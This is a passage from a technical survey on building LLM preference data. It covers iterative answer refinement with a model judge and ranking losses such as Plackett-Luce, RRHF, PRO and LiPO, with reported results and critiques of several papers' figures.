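- The measures of success differ. In the same runs in which the average reward fell, GPT-4o judged that the cleaned model won or tied in 58% to 68% of comparisons.

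Yeh and Li say that removing 20% to 30% of the data works best. That fits their results on Anthropic-HH, where the reward peaked at 30%, but not those on UltraFeedback. Removing a fixed share is risky in any case, since datasets contain different amounts of noise.

The same caution applies to fixed margins. *ξ-DPO* (2026) presents a variant of DPO that gives less weight to pairs whose gap, measured with the student's initial probabilities, exceeds a threshold. The best tested threshold left 5% of pairs above it in a dataset with small gaps, but only 0.1% in a dataset with large gaps. Using the large-gap setting on the small-gap dataset sharply degraded the model, which began to repeat itself. A builder who borrows "a margin of 2 or 3" from AIR should therefore plot the gaps in the new data, then train a small student at two or three thresholds before filtering the full set.

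## Building a chain by repeated refinement

The pairing rules above start from answers that models wrote independently. A builder can also create the ranking as the answers are written, by having a model repeatedly improve one answer. *Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline developed at Meta that does this, starting a preference chain from each answer in an instruction-tuning mixture.

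### The loop

One model, such as Llama 3.3 70B, does all the work:

1. Take a prompt and the mixture's answer to it.
2. Ask the model for written feedback on the answer, using criteria such as accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance.
3. Ask the model to revise the answer in light of that feedback.
4. Show the model the old and new versions. It grades both on each criterion, adds up the grades, picks a winner and gives a short reason. The two versions swap places from one comparison to the next.
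5. If the new version wins, add it to the chain and return to step 2. Otherwise, keep the old version and stop. The loop also stops after ten rounds.

The idea of revising from written feedback comes from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023). One model writes an answer, criticizes it and revises it for up to four rounds, stopping early if the feedback indicates that no more work is needed. The last version is normally the output. No judge compares it with earlier versions, so a bad revision can replace a good answer.

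Self-Refine worked well where quality is a matter of taste. For dialogue replies, evaluators preferred GPT-4's refined version to its first draft 74.6% of the time. On school mathematics, GPT-4 improved only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Models often failed to notice their mistakes, and ChatGPT responded that everything looked good for 94% of the mathematics answers. Madaan and colleagues read 35 failed refinements of code and mathematics. In 61% of them the feedback suggested the wrong fix, in 33% it put the error in the wrong place, and in only 6% the model applied good feedback incorrectly. A judge can discard the resulting bad revisions, but it doesn't improve the feedback.

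### A short example

Suppose the mixture's answer to the question about stale bread is "The starch in bread hardens faster in the fridge." An invented run of Refine-n-Judge might go like this:

| Round | Feedback | New version | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no reason and no advice | "Cold makes the starch in bread form crystals, which hardens the crumb. Keep bread at room temperature." | New |
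| 2 | Ignores long storage | "Cold makes the starch in bread form crystals, which hardens the crumb. Keep bread at room temperature, or freeze it to make it last." | New |
| 3 | Could be more engaging | The same text, plus "Storing food well is a great way to enjoy it and cut waste!" | Old |

The resulting chain has three answers, the original and the first two revisions. Building it took nine model calls, three per round. The judge compared only neighbouring answers, so placing the second revision above the original is an assumption. The third revision lost to the second, but the judge never compared it with the other two answers. It is clearly better than the original in this example, so it does not belong at the bottom of the chain.

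Cayir and colleagues ran the pipeline on 78,000 prompts from the Tülu 3 instruction data, and most chains had only one or two refinements. A chain with a single refinement gives an ordinary preference pair.

### Tests of the loop

Cayir and colleagues tested whether refinement beats sampling by having the same model write ten answers to each prompt and choose the best. GPT-4 preferred the refined answer 98.4% of the time. Refinement took 3.4 rounds on average, so the two methods used a similar number of calls. But the refiner worked from a list of criteria that GPT-4 would probably also reward, while the ten samples seem to have come from the question alone. A fairer test would give the sampler the same criteria.

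They also compared refined answers with a single new answer from the same model. GPT-4 preferred the refined answers 84.8% to 89.0% of the time on three datasets. On a fourth, the model had to give the correct acronym for a title, so answers could be scored without a judge. Refined answers were right 81.2% of the time and new answers 74.8%. This improvement of 6.4 percentage points is far smaller than GPT-4's preferences suggest.

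One experiment compared the loop with and without the judge. After one or two rounds, GPT-4 chose the two versions about equally often, which makes sense because the judge had rejected little by then. With more rounds, the version with the judge won up to 72.5% of comparisons. Without a judge, answers tended to grow longer, and the fifth revision beat the second only 33% of the time, compared with 81% with a judge. That gap overstates the judge's benefit, because a chain with a judge reaches a fifth revision only if the judge has accepted all five. The 81% therefore comes from prompts on which refinement was going well, while the loop without a judge continues for every prompt.

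The last set of tests began with deliberately flawed answers, many of which GPT-4 wrote. One wrong answer, from a set of common misconceptions, was that swallowed watermelon seeds grow in the stomach.

| Flaw in the starting answer | Change after refinement |
|---|---|
| Wrong acronym | Accuracy up about 85% |
| Too wordy | Length down 52% |
| Unhelpful | GPT-4's helpfulness score up 66% |
| Misleading | GPT-4's truthfulness score up 92% |

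The loop can fix a bad answer, but writing a new answer from scratch would also remove most of these flaws, and a well-made mixture contains few answers this bad. The drop in length is the most useful result because it shows that refinement does not always make answers longer.

### Where the judge starts guessing

The reliability of a chain depends on the verdicts that order it. Cayir and colleagues gave the judge each pair of neighbouring answers ten more times, in random order. It always chose the first revision over the original. Over the first four refinements, its agreement with its earlier verdicts fell from 100% to 80%. When it compared the final answer with the revision it had rejected, agreement was close to 50%, the level expected by chance.

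The rejected revision is therefore about as good as the answer before it, as far as this judge can tell, which makes it unsuitable as the rejected response in a pair. Those 50% verdicts also determine when the loop stops, which affects which links stay in the chain. If the judge's verdict is random when it rejects a revision, it was probably random when it accepted some of the previous ones. A mixture of 60% clear verdicts and 40% random ones would produce 80% agreement.

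A simple model shows how many random links this can add. Suppose that after some point the revisions are no better and no worse than the answers they replace, and the judge accepts each one with probability $p$. The chance of adding exactly $k$ such links before the loop stops is $p^k(1-p)$, ignoring the limit of ten rounds, and the average number is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 1/2$, half the chains gain at least one randomly ordered link, and the average is one such link per chain. If a revision must win in both positions and the two verdicts are independent, $p$ falls to 1/4. Then only a quarter of the chains gain any randomly ordered links, and the average falls to a third of a link per chain.

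Cayir and colleagues suggest having several judges vote or using a different model for the later rounds. A builder can also keep the chain but ignore the order of its last two answers. Comparing answers that are further apart in the chain is safer. In a separate comparison of answers from the chains, the fourth revision beat the original every time.

### Fine-tuning on the final answers

Cayir and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, both already trained as assistants, on the Tülu 3 prompts. They trained one version of each model on the original answers and another on the final answer in each refined chain. AlpacaEval, the predecessor of AlpacaEval 2, compares a model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model.

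| Model | Training data | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval 2 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | None | 70.5 | 24.9 | 6.3 |
| 8B | Original answers | 79.3 | 34.8 | 6.9 |
| 8B | Refined answers | 84.8 | 37.5 | 7.5 |
| 70B | None | 85.1 | 39.4 | 8.2 |
| 70B | Original answers | 88.2 | 51.7 | 8.4 |
| 70B | Refined answers | 90.5 | 54.3 | 8.6 |

Training on refined answers gave better results than training on the original answers on every test, but the gains were modest. The abstract reports a 19% increase on MT-Bench, which is the 8B model's rise from 6.3 to 7.5. That figure includes the benefit of fine-tuning on Tülu 3 data as well as the benefit of refinement. Compared with training on the original answers, the increase is 9% for the 8B model and 2% for the 70B model. The abstract also reports a 5% increase on both versions of AlpacaEval, but the 8B model's gain over training on the original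 answers was 5.5 points on the first version and only 2.7 on the second.

Other figures in the paper disagree with one another:

| Result | In the text | In the results tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 prefers the 8B model trained on refined answers | 70% | 61.6% |
| GPT-4 prefers the 70B model trained on refined answers | 75% | 68.5% |
| Highest preference from any judge | 80.1% | 72.1% |
| 70B model on AlpacaEval | 91.8 | 90.5 |
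| 70B model on AlpacaEval 2 | 53.0 | 54.3 |

The abstract's preference figure, "over 74%", is also higher than any in the tables. The tables seem the safer source, because they give results for every model and judge. They still show a consistent preference for refined answers, from 61.6% to 72.1% across the judges GPT-4, Gemini, Claude and Llama 3.3 70B. Llama gave the highest figure for both students, possibly because it favours the kind of text it writes.

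Two limits matter more than these discrepancies. First, training used only the last answer in each chain, as ordinary SFT data, so the experiment does not test the chains as preference data. Losses that use a full ranking exist, but Cayir and colleagues did not try them.

Second, the experiments include no model trained on a single rewrite of each answer, or on a new answer, by the same Llama model. Llama 3.3 70B may write better answers than many in the original data. If so, one rewrite could provide most of the gain with far less compute, and the judge and the later rounds would add little.

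### One revision or a new answer

An earlier paper, *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024), compared three ways of building preference data. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. For the first dataset, GPT-4 Turbo revised each answer, changing as little as possible. The revision became the chosen response and the original answer the rejected one. For the second, GPT-4 Turbo wrote a new answer without revising Llama's. For the third, it picked the better of two Llama answers.

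They trained the student on each dataset in several ways. The table shows the gain at the best of 18 checkpoints on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers:

| Chosen and rejected responses | SFT on chosen | DPO | APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over draft | 0.65 / 2.70 | 0.55 / 5.05 | 7.65 / 5.95 |
| New GPT-4 Turbo answer over draft | 2.45 / 5.05 | −5.00 / −3.10 | −1.70 / unclear |
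| Better of two student answers | 0.65 / 4.20 | 4.00 / 5.20 | 4.65 / 5.35 |

(For the unclear entry, the paper gives a best score that is lower than the average, which is impossible.)

For SFT, new answers worked better than revisions on both versions. That adds to the doubt about Refine-n-Judge, which also used SFT. The comparison is not exact, because GPT-4 Turbo had to stay close to a weaker model's draft, whereas Meta's refiner had no such limit and worked over several rounds.

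In preference training the opposite happened, with new answers from the stronger model making the student worse and revisions improving it. A new answer differs from the draft in length, structure and tone as well as quality, and the student can learn any of these differences. A revision keeps most of the draft, so quality accounts for a larger share of the difference. In AIR, always rejecting the student's own response also left the model worse than it started. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues always rejected the student's response too, but the model did not get worse when the chosen response was a revision of the rejected one.

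Revisions have a weakness with DPO, however. They did no better than the pairs of student answers, and on one version of the test they did clearly worse. A possible reason is likelihood displacement, since the two responses share most of their words. APO-zero, which D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed, controls each log-ratio separately instead of only the difference between them:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\beta\,h(y_l)\big)$$

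The first term falls only when the chosen response becomes more likely, and the second only when the rejected response becomes less likely. Revisions gave their best results with this loss. The best-of-18 figures are noisy, but revisions with APO-zero also had the best average over all checkpoints of any combination.

### Keeping everything but the mistake

Revision is especially useful when a response fails one specific requirement. If a prompt asks for a story with a given last sentence, two independent samples may be completely different stories, with the ending only one of many differences. In *SPaR*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2024) used two artificial tasks to test whether the other differences matter.

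In one task, the model had to write a letter a set number of times, in uppercase or lowercase. The rejected response was in lowercase and had the wrong count. When the chosen response was in uppercase, the model quickly learned to write in uppercase but learned less about counting than when both responses were in lowercase. In the other task, the model had to write a story that began and ended with given sentences. It improved when the chosen response repaired the rejected story, but ended up worse than before training when the chosen response told a different story.

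SPaR uses this idea to build full datasets. A copy of the student, trained as a refiner, finds responses that break an instruction and writes several revisions of each. It checks the revisions and keeps revising the failures until one passes. The original failure and the successful revision form a DPO pair. After three rounds, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average on IFEval rose from 77.9 to 81.8, and its score on FollowBench, which includes more subjective constraints, rose from 63.5 to 68.8. Removing refinement lowered scores by 2.6 points on IFEval's strictest measure and 3.1 on FollowBench. Trying several revisions instead of one accounted for 2.0 and 1.7 points, respectively.

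The refiner also judges its own work, as the model in Refine-n-Judge does. To test its verdicts, Cheng and colleagues had the fully trained refiner and GPT-4o judge the same revisions. GPT-4o rated 79.0% of the refiner's revisions successful, and the same share of GPT-4o mini's. The refiner rated 90.5% of its own revisions successful, but only 71.0% of GPT-4o mini's. An outside judge can reveal this kind of bias toward a model's own revisions, which in Refine-n-Judge would matter most in the first comparison, where the model judges its own revision against an answer from the mixture.

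### Trusting the order without a judge

The easiest way to turn a chain into preference data is to assume that the last answer is better than the first. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ARIES* with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. They first trained it to improve a given answer, since models of this size often make their answers worse when they try to refine them. After three rounds of refining its own answers, an ordinary DPO model's score on Arena-Hard fell from 16.5 to 12.6, while the score of the model with the extra training rose from 17.4 to 23.5.

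That model then wrote chains of four answers, for 5,000 prompts in the first round and 10,000 in the second. Zeng and colleagues compared two ways to choose the training pair. The figures are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for answers without refinement:

| Pair from each chain | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last answer over first, no scoring | 19.1% | 23.9% | 28.4% |
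| Best over worst, according to a reward model | 19.1% | 32.7% | 45.0% |

Training on the unscored order improved the student by 9.3 points, so the order contains useful information. Scoring the four answers almost tripled the gain. Position in the chain is therefore a weak label, and a builder who has a reward model should use it to rerank the finished chain. With the same reward model, chains also produced better students than independent samples did, though these students had a training objective designed for refinement. This is better evidence for chains as preference data than the SFT results of Cayir and colleagues, but each pair still uses only two of the four answers.

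### When revising makes answers worse

Refinement is riskier for reasoning problems. *Contextual Drag* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B became less accurate with each round of refinement, while majority voting over independent solutions steadily improved its accuracy. The paper attributes the decline to errors in the draft, which bias the model's next attempt. GPT-OSS-20B was among the worst affected models in the study, so the decline may be smaller for others. For prompts with checkable answers, it is safer to build pairs from independent samples using an automatic check.

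Recent pipelines add safeguards against bad revisions. *R2-Write* (2026), which builds SFT data for open-ended writing, keeps a revision only if a judge scores it higher than the previous version. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) allows up to five rounds and keeps the last version only if it scores higher than the original. This prevents a series of small misjudgments from producing a final answer worse than the original. The two checks work well together, since comparing the last version with the original doesn't show how the intermediate versions rank.

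A further test can show whether the written feedback contributes anything. When Madaan and colleagues replaced specific feedback with general advice, and then with none, ChatGPT's score for speeding up code fell only from 27.5 to 26.0 and then 24.8. Its score for rewriting reviews with the opposite sentiment fell from 43.2 to 31.2 and then to zero. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a stricter control, which gives each answer the feedback meant for another. If the revisions improve as much as they do with the right feedback, the gain comes from the second attempt.

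Human ratings suggest that refining an already good answer improves it modestly. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), a model revised answers that experts had voted the best available, using either the experts' written critiques or their votes. In a blind test, participants rated the originals 6.87 out of 10 on average, the critique-based revisions 7.33 and the vote-based revisions 7.29. Both improvements were statistically significant, but the difference between the two kinds of revision was not.

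Sometimes the prompt needs refining instead. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) has the student answer each prompt twice and revises the prompt if the lower of the two rewards falls below a threshold. The student then answers the revised prompt, and this repeats until both answers reach the threshold or the round limit is hit. This could save some of the vague prompts that Yeh and Li found among mislabelled pairs.

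### Using doubtful verdicts for SFT

If the judge is often wrong, a builder may get more from its verdicts by improving the SFT data than by training on pairs. Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested this on mathematics, database queries and safe instruction following. Small models supplied both the flawed starting answers and the unreliable comparisons. The method works as follows:

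1. Split the SFT data in half and train a model on each half.
2. Have each model write new answers to the prompts it did not train on, so that it cannot repeat memorized mistakes.
3. Compare each new answer with the old one, and replace the old one if it loses. At most 15% of the answers change in a round.
4. Train a new model from scratch on the updated data, and repeat.

This beat DPO in all four experiments that used unreliable comparisons. DPO needed a large $\beta$ to avoid learning the annotator's mistakes, but a large $\beta$ kept the student too close to a starting model that had learned from flawed answers. With reliable comparisons, DPO did improve the student. Even an unreliable judge was useful, since replacing answers without any comparison made the results worse.

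These answers are new attempts rather than revisions, and the annotators were deliberately weak. The results therefore apply only loosely to Refine-n-Judge, but they support using the final answers for SFT when the judge is close to guessing. The early links, on which the judge's verdicts are consistent, are better candidates for preference training.

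## Training on the whole ranking instead of one pair

Training on only the best and worst of eight ranked responses to a prompt leaves the other six unused. Eight responses without ties give 28 comparisons, and this pair is just one of them, usually the most obvious. It teaches the student that a very good answer is better than a very bad one, but not what separates a very good answer from a decent one. Ranking losses also use the other six responses. In most of the experiments below, including the extra responses helps more than using their exact order.

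### The Plackett-Luce model

Plackett and Luce devised their model of rankings independently, as *Preference Models assume Proportional Hazards of Utilities* (2025) recounts. It treats a ranking as a series of choices: pick the best of all the responses, then the best of the rest, and so on until one is left. In each round, a response's chance of winning is proportional to $e$ raised to its score. If $y_1$ is the best response and $y_K$ the worst, the probability of the whole order is

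$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \succ \dots \succ y_K \mid x) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} \frac{e^{r(x,y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r(x,y_j)}}$$

With two responses this is the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues show in an appendix that DPO carries over to longer rankings. The score is again $\beta h(y)$, which they call the implicit reward, because the term that depends only on the prompt cancels here too. The loss for one ranking is

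$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\beta h(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\beta h(y_j)}}$$

Suppose the bread answers A, B and C have implicit rewards of 1, 0 and −1. A wins the first round with probability 0.665, and B then beats C with probability 0.731. The correct order therefore has probability 0.665 × 0.731, or about 0.49, and a loss of 0.72. The reverse order has probability of about 0.02 and a loss of 3.72. At the start of training, all implicit rewards are zero, so each of the six possible orders has probability 1/6.

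The losses differ in how they treat the middle answer. This table gives the push on each answer's log-probability in the first training step, in units of $\beta$:

| Loss | A (best) | B (middle) | C (worst) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, A over C | +0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| A over B and A over C, as two pairs | +1.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| All three pairs | +1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |
| A against B and C together | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.33 |
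| Full Plackett-Luce order | +0.67 | +0.17 | −0.83 |

At first, training on all three pairs gives the same gradient as training on A over C alone, but twice as large. Once the implicit rewards for A, B and C reach 1, 0 and −1, the weight on A over C has fallen from 0.50 to 0.12, while the weights on A over B and B over C are still 0.27. Most of the weight is then on the closer comparisons, which is useful if their labels are right.

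### The early ranking losses

Most of the first ranking methods date from 2023, when the usual alternative was reinforcement learning with PPO, an algorithm that needs several models in memory at once. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, replaced it with a simple rule. Let $p_i$ be the average log-probability per token that the student gives to response $i$, and $r_i$ its reward. The loss is

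$$\sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; p_i - p_j)$$

plus the SFT loss on the best response. A pair contributes nothing once the student has it in the right order, however narrowly. Yuan and colleagues trained Alpaca 7B on six responses per prompt, four from the student and two from Anthropic-HH, a dataset of human comparisons between chatbot replies. The average reward rose from −1.18 to between −1.03 and −0.96, depending on how they sampled, compared with −1.03 for PPO. Human annotators found the two methods about equal, with 27 wins, 48 ties and 25 losses for RRHF. The trained student's reward was close to that of the best response in each sample, so the method may mainly teach the student to imitate its best answers. The team also reused Alpaca's instruction-tuning prompts, with responses from ChatGPT, InstructGPT, LLaMA and Alpaca, and got a better model than SFT gave for similar resources.

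Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Tuna*, built directly on an instruction-tuning mixture, the 52,000 prompts behind Alpaca. They trained the already instruction-tuned model in two stages:

1. The teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, writes four responses to each prompt. Their order comes from the probability the teacher gives to each one, adjusted for length, so this stage needs no judge.
2. The student writes four responses to each of 13,000 prompts. GPT-4 scores them on qualities such as accuracy and level of detail, and ranks them by total score.

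Tuna's loss resembles RRHF's but requires a larger margin between responses that are further apart in rank. The first-ranked response must exceed the second by 0.1 in average log-probability and the fourth by 0.3. On 80 open-ended questions, GPT-4 preferred the model to Alpaca 68% of the time after the first stage of training and 86% after both stages. The human evaluation is better evidence because GPT-4 also ranked the training data. Annotators ranked five systems, with five points for first place and one for last. Tuna averaged 3.80, a PPO model 2.95 and Alpaca 2.13.

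The choice of ranker matters. Training on GPT-4's own 13,000 rankings of Alpaca's responses raised the student's score on a set of 119 unfamiliar tasks from 36.0 to 37.7. Li, Liu and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on GPT-4's rankings and used it to rank Alpaca's responses to all 52,000 prompts. This gave four times as many rankings, but training on them lowered the student's score from 36.0 to 34.2.

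PRO, from Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, uses the Plackett-Luce formula, with the average log-probability per token as the score and no reference model. It adds an SFT loss on the best response and scales each comparison by the difference in reward, so a response only slightly worse than the winner gets a milder penalty. The team trained LLaMA 7B on Anthropic-HH, first with its original pairs and then with a third response from another model:

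| Training data | SFT on the best response | DPO | PRO | PRO, first round only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 48.83 | 52.75 | 55.35 | same as PRO |
| Plus a response from Alpaca | 57.66 | 59.27 | 58.72 | 58.11 |
| Plus a response from ChatGPT | 63.83 | 64.10 | 67.97 | 67.75 |

The figures are average rewards from a model that the team did not use for training. Song and colleagues conclude that longer rankings give better results, but the added response was often better than the original two. SFT, which uses the ranking only to choose the best response, gained 15 points from ChatGPT's answers, more than PRO did. The last column tests the order more directly. Keeping only the round in which the best response is compared with all the others lowers the reward by just 0.2 to 0.6 points.

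Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, borrowed from research on search engines, which also have to put a list of results in order. They point out that Plackett-Luce ignores the size of the gaps. Three responses with scores of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 get the same treatment as three with 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Their preferred loss, LiPO-λ, uses every pair but multiplies each pair's DPO loss by

$$\left|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\right| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

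Here $\psi$ is a response's quality score between 0 and 1, and $\tau$ is the rank the student currently gives it. The first factor gives more weight to pairs with a wide gap in quality, and the second gives more weight to pairs that include a response near the top of the list. If the student ranks both lists correctly, the pair of best and worst responses gets about 50 times as much weight in the first list as in the second.

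They sampled eight responses per prompt from the student and had an 11-billion-parameter ranker compare every pair. The figures are win rates against the dataset's own answers, with Google's PaLM 2 as the judge:

| Student and task | All pairs, DPO | Full order, Plackett-Luce | LiPO-λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 770M, Reddit summaries | 67.1% | 67.1% | 68.3% |
| 770M, dialogue | 44.8% | 43.3% | 47.9% |
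| 11B, Reddit summaries | 82.4% | 82.0% | 83.8% |
| 11B, dialogue | 68.8% | 68.8% | 69.8% |

Weighting the pairs by their gaps helped a little, while the full order never did clearly better than plain DPO on all pairs.

### Chain of Hindsight

Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, joined the rated answers to a prompt into one training text, with "Bad" before the worse answer and "Good" before the better one, and used no ranking loss. The model learns to predict the answers' tokens but not the labels, and it conditions the later answer on the earlier one. At test time, the prompt ends with "Good". Because the two answers are often similar, the model could lower its loss by copying from the first, so they hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random.

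For summaries, human raters preferred Chain of Hindsight to SFT by 44.0% to 28.2% and to reinforcement learning by 45.3% to 30.8%. They also preferred it, by 42.3% to 29.6%, to a model trained with the same kind of labels but on one answer at a time, which suggests that training on the answers together helps. Song and colleagues got the opposite result on Anthropic-HH, where Chain of Hindsight scored 45.00 and SFT scored 48.83. The format suits a preference chain because the answers can be listed from worst to best, but the text gets longer with each answer.

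These methods are now mainly of historical interest. The large open recipes covered earlier, Tülu 3, Olmo 3 and LLM-jp-4, all train on pairs with DPO. The Plackett-Luce formula has lasted better than the early losses. *STAIF* (2026) trains models on complex instructions using only the formula's first round, which compares the best response with all the rest. *Follow the Winners* (2026) derives the full formula as one of several possible objectives for reinforcement fine-tuning.

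### Four ways to use the same ranking

Early papers often changed the responses and the loss together, but Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) held the responses fixed in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, since retitled *Permutative Preference Alignment*. For each UltraFeedback prompt, they combined the dataset's four responses with five from a trained Llama-3-8B model and scored all nine with the reward model ArmoRM. They kept the two best, the two worst and four of the others. Their own loss approximates a standard measure of search rankings, in which errors near the top lower the score most.

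The table shows win rates against the SFT model the student started from. Each average covers four measures, which are AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and two reward models. The averages for Qwen2 0.5B were calculated from the four published figures.

| Loss | Mistral 7B, AlpacaEval | Mistral 7B, average | Qwen2 0.5B, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst | 74.8% | 67.4% | 57.1% |
| Best against each other response | 86.7% | 79.2% | 58.1% |
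| All pairs | 82.8% | 78.3% | 58.7% |
| Full order, Plackett-Luce | 83.5% | 79.4% | 58.2% |
| All pairs, weighted as in LiPO-λ | 86.1% | 80.7% | 58.8% |
| Approximate search measure | 87.5% | 80.9% | 60.2% |

For Mistral, training on several comparisons instead of one pair added 11 to 13 points, and the choice among the other five losses mattered far less. Comparing the best response with each of the others worked about as well as using the full order, although it ignores how the other seven compare with one another.

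However, the single pair was probably a weak baseline. The worst of eight responses from mixed sources will often come from one of UltraFeedback's obsolete models, and Xiao and colleagues found that such extremes make poor rejected responses. Training on a pair with a moderate gap might have produced much of the same improvement, but Zhao and colleagues did not test this. The result for Qwen also suggests that a gain of 12 points is not typical.

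Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Preference Optimization*, divide the responses into two sets and ignore the order within each. Responses that score above the prompt's average form the chosen set $Y^+$, and the rest form the rejected set $Y^-$. The loss is

$$-\log \frac{\sum_{y \in Y^+} e^{\beta h(y)}}{\sum_{y \in Y^+ \cup Y^-} e^{\beta h(y)}}$$

With one response in each set, this is DPO. A weighted version gives more influence to responses far from the average. They trained two SFT models on UltraFeedback's responses, with these length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores on Arena-Hard:

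| Loss | Mistral 7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, one pair | 16.6% / 12.7 | 16.9% / 18.5 |
| Best against all the rest together | 15.2% / 10.1 | 17.3% / 15.9 |
| Set against set | 18.4% / 13.2 | 18.4% / 18.4 |
| Set against set, weighted | 20.3% / 12.8 | 20.1% / 18.5 |

Here, training on the best response against the rest worked no better overall than training on one pair. The loss differs slightly from the one Zhao's team used, which averaged separate comparisons, while this one compares the best response with the whole group at once. The data probably matter more than this difference. UltraFeedback's lists are short and ties are frequent, so the second-best response is often a good one, and this loss pushes it down along with the worst. The set loss can place both good responses on the same side of the comparison.

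Gupta and colleagues also report 49.0% for the set loss when Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote its own responses, compared with 40.3% for DPO. That comparison is less informative because they took the DPO figure from another paper. Xiao and colleagues ran ordinary DPO on the same model and prompts and scored within four points of the set loss.

### When the order is wrong

Beyond the best and worst responses, a full ranking mostly adds information about the middle, where rankings are least reliable. If a comparison is right with probability $p$, its average effect on the gradient in the correct direction is proportional to $2p - 1$. A comparison that is right 95% of the time therefore has 90% of the effect of one that is always right, and a comparison that is right 55% of the time has 10%. As training continues, the clear comparisons lose weight while the doubtful ones keep theirs, so noise makes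 up a growing share of the gradient.

Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, change the Plackett-Luce loss to allow for such errors. They assume that the recorded ranking may be wrong with a probability of up to $\rho$, and that if it is wrong, it is wrong in the most damaging way:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{recorded order}) + \rho \max_{\text{all orders}} \mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}$$

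The team proves that the worst order is the student's own ranking reversed, so there is no need to search the more than 3.6 million possible orders of ten responses. The numerators in the Plackett-Luce formula are the same for every order, and the denominators are largest when the highest-scoring responses are picked last.

The extra term discourages overconfidence. Take the three bread answers, with implicit rewards of $s$, 0 and $-s$, and set $\rho$ to 0.05:

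| $s$ | Ordinary loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.64 |

The ordinary loss keeps falling as the student widens the gap between the answers' scores, whereas the robust loss starts to rise again. Wu and colleagues also prove that training converges. On a fixed dataset, it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible loss after a number of examples proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. When the student generates new responses during training, they prove only that it approaches a point where the loss is nearly flat. Both proofs assume that a response's score is a linear function of the model's parameters, apart from a term shared by all responses to the prompt. Real language models do not satisfy this assumption, so the proofs support the method but do not guarantee that it works in practice.

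Their experiments measure how much different ranking errors harm the trained model. They corrupted UltraFeedback's four-response rankings, trained Qwen3 8B on them, and tested how well the model's scores reproduced clean rankings of other responses. They measured agreement with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for random ones.

| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett-Luce | Robust, $\rho = 0.05$ |
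|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Two closest neighbours swapped in every ranking | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| A worse response moved to the top in 40% of rankings | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| A worse response moved to the top in every ranking | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

With clean labels, training on the full order scored 0.046 higher than DPO. Swapping the two closest neighbours in every ranking reduced its score to 0.322, almost the same as DPO on clean pairs, so small errors can erase nearly all of the gain. The swaps also lowered DPO's score, so training on the full order still did better. Errors at the top of the ranking were much more harmful. For Qwen3 0.6B, training on the full order scored slightly lower than DPO even with clean labels (0.288 against 0.298).

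Ranking existing responses well does not guarantee better writing, so the team ran a second experiment in which the student generated responses during training and a reward model ranked them. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

| Responses per prompt | $\rho$ | Reward model prefers it to the SFT model | GPT-4 prefers it to the dataset's chosen response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 67.2% | 25.0% |
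| 4 | 0 | 65.6% | 23.8% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 69.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 | 0.05 | 71.9% | 28.9% |

Without the correction, training on four responses was no better than training on two. Wu and colleagues conclude that robustness makes longer lists more useful, but the correction also improved training on pairs, which accounts for much of the total gain. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 256 prompts, on which differences of two or three points could be chance. The method also depends on the value of $\rho$, and at $\rho = 0.02$ the correction did not improve the results for four responses.

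### When a full list is worth its cost

Training time grows with the number of responses because the student computes a probability for each one. Four responses take about twice as long as two, whichever ranking loss the builder uses. But if the builder stores all six pairs from those four responses as separate DPO examples, the student processes twelve responses. Labelling can cost more than training, especially if a ranker compares every pair, as in the work of Liu, Qin and colleagues.

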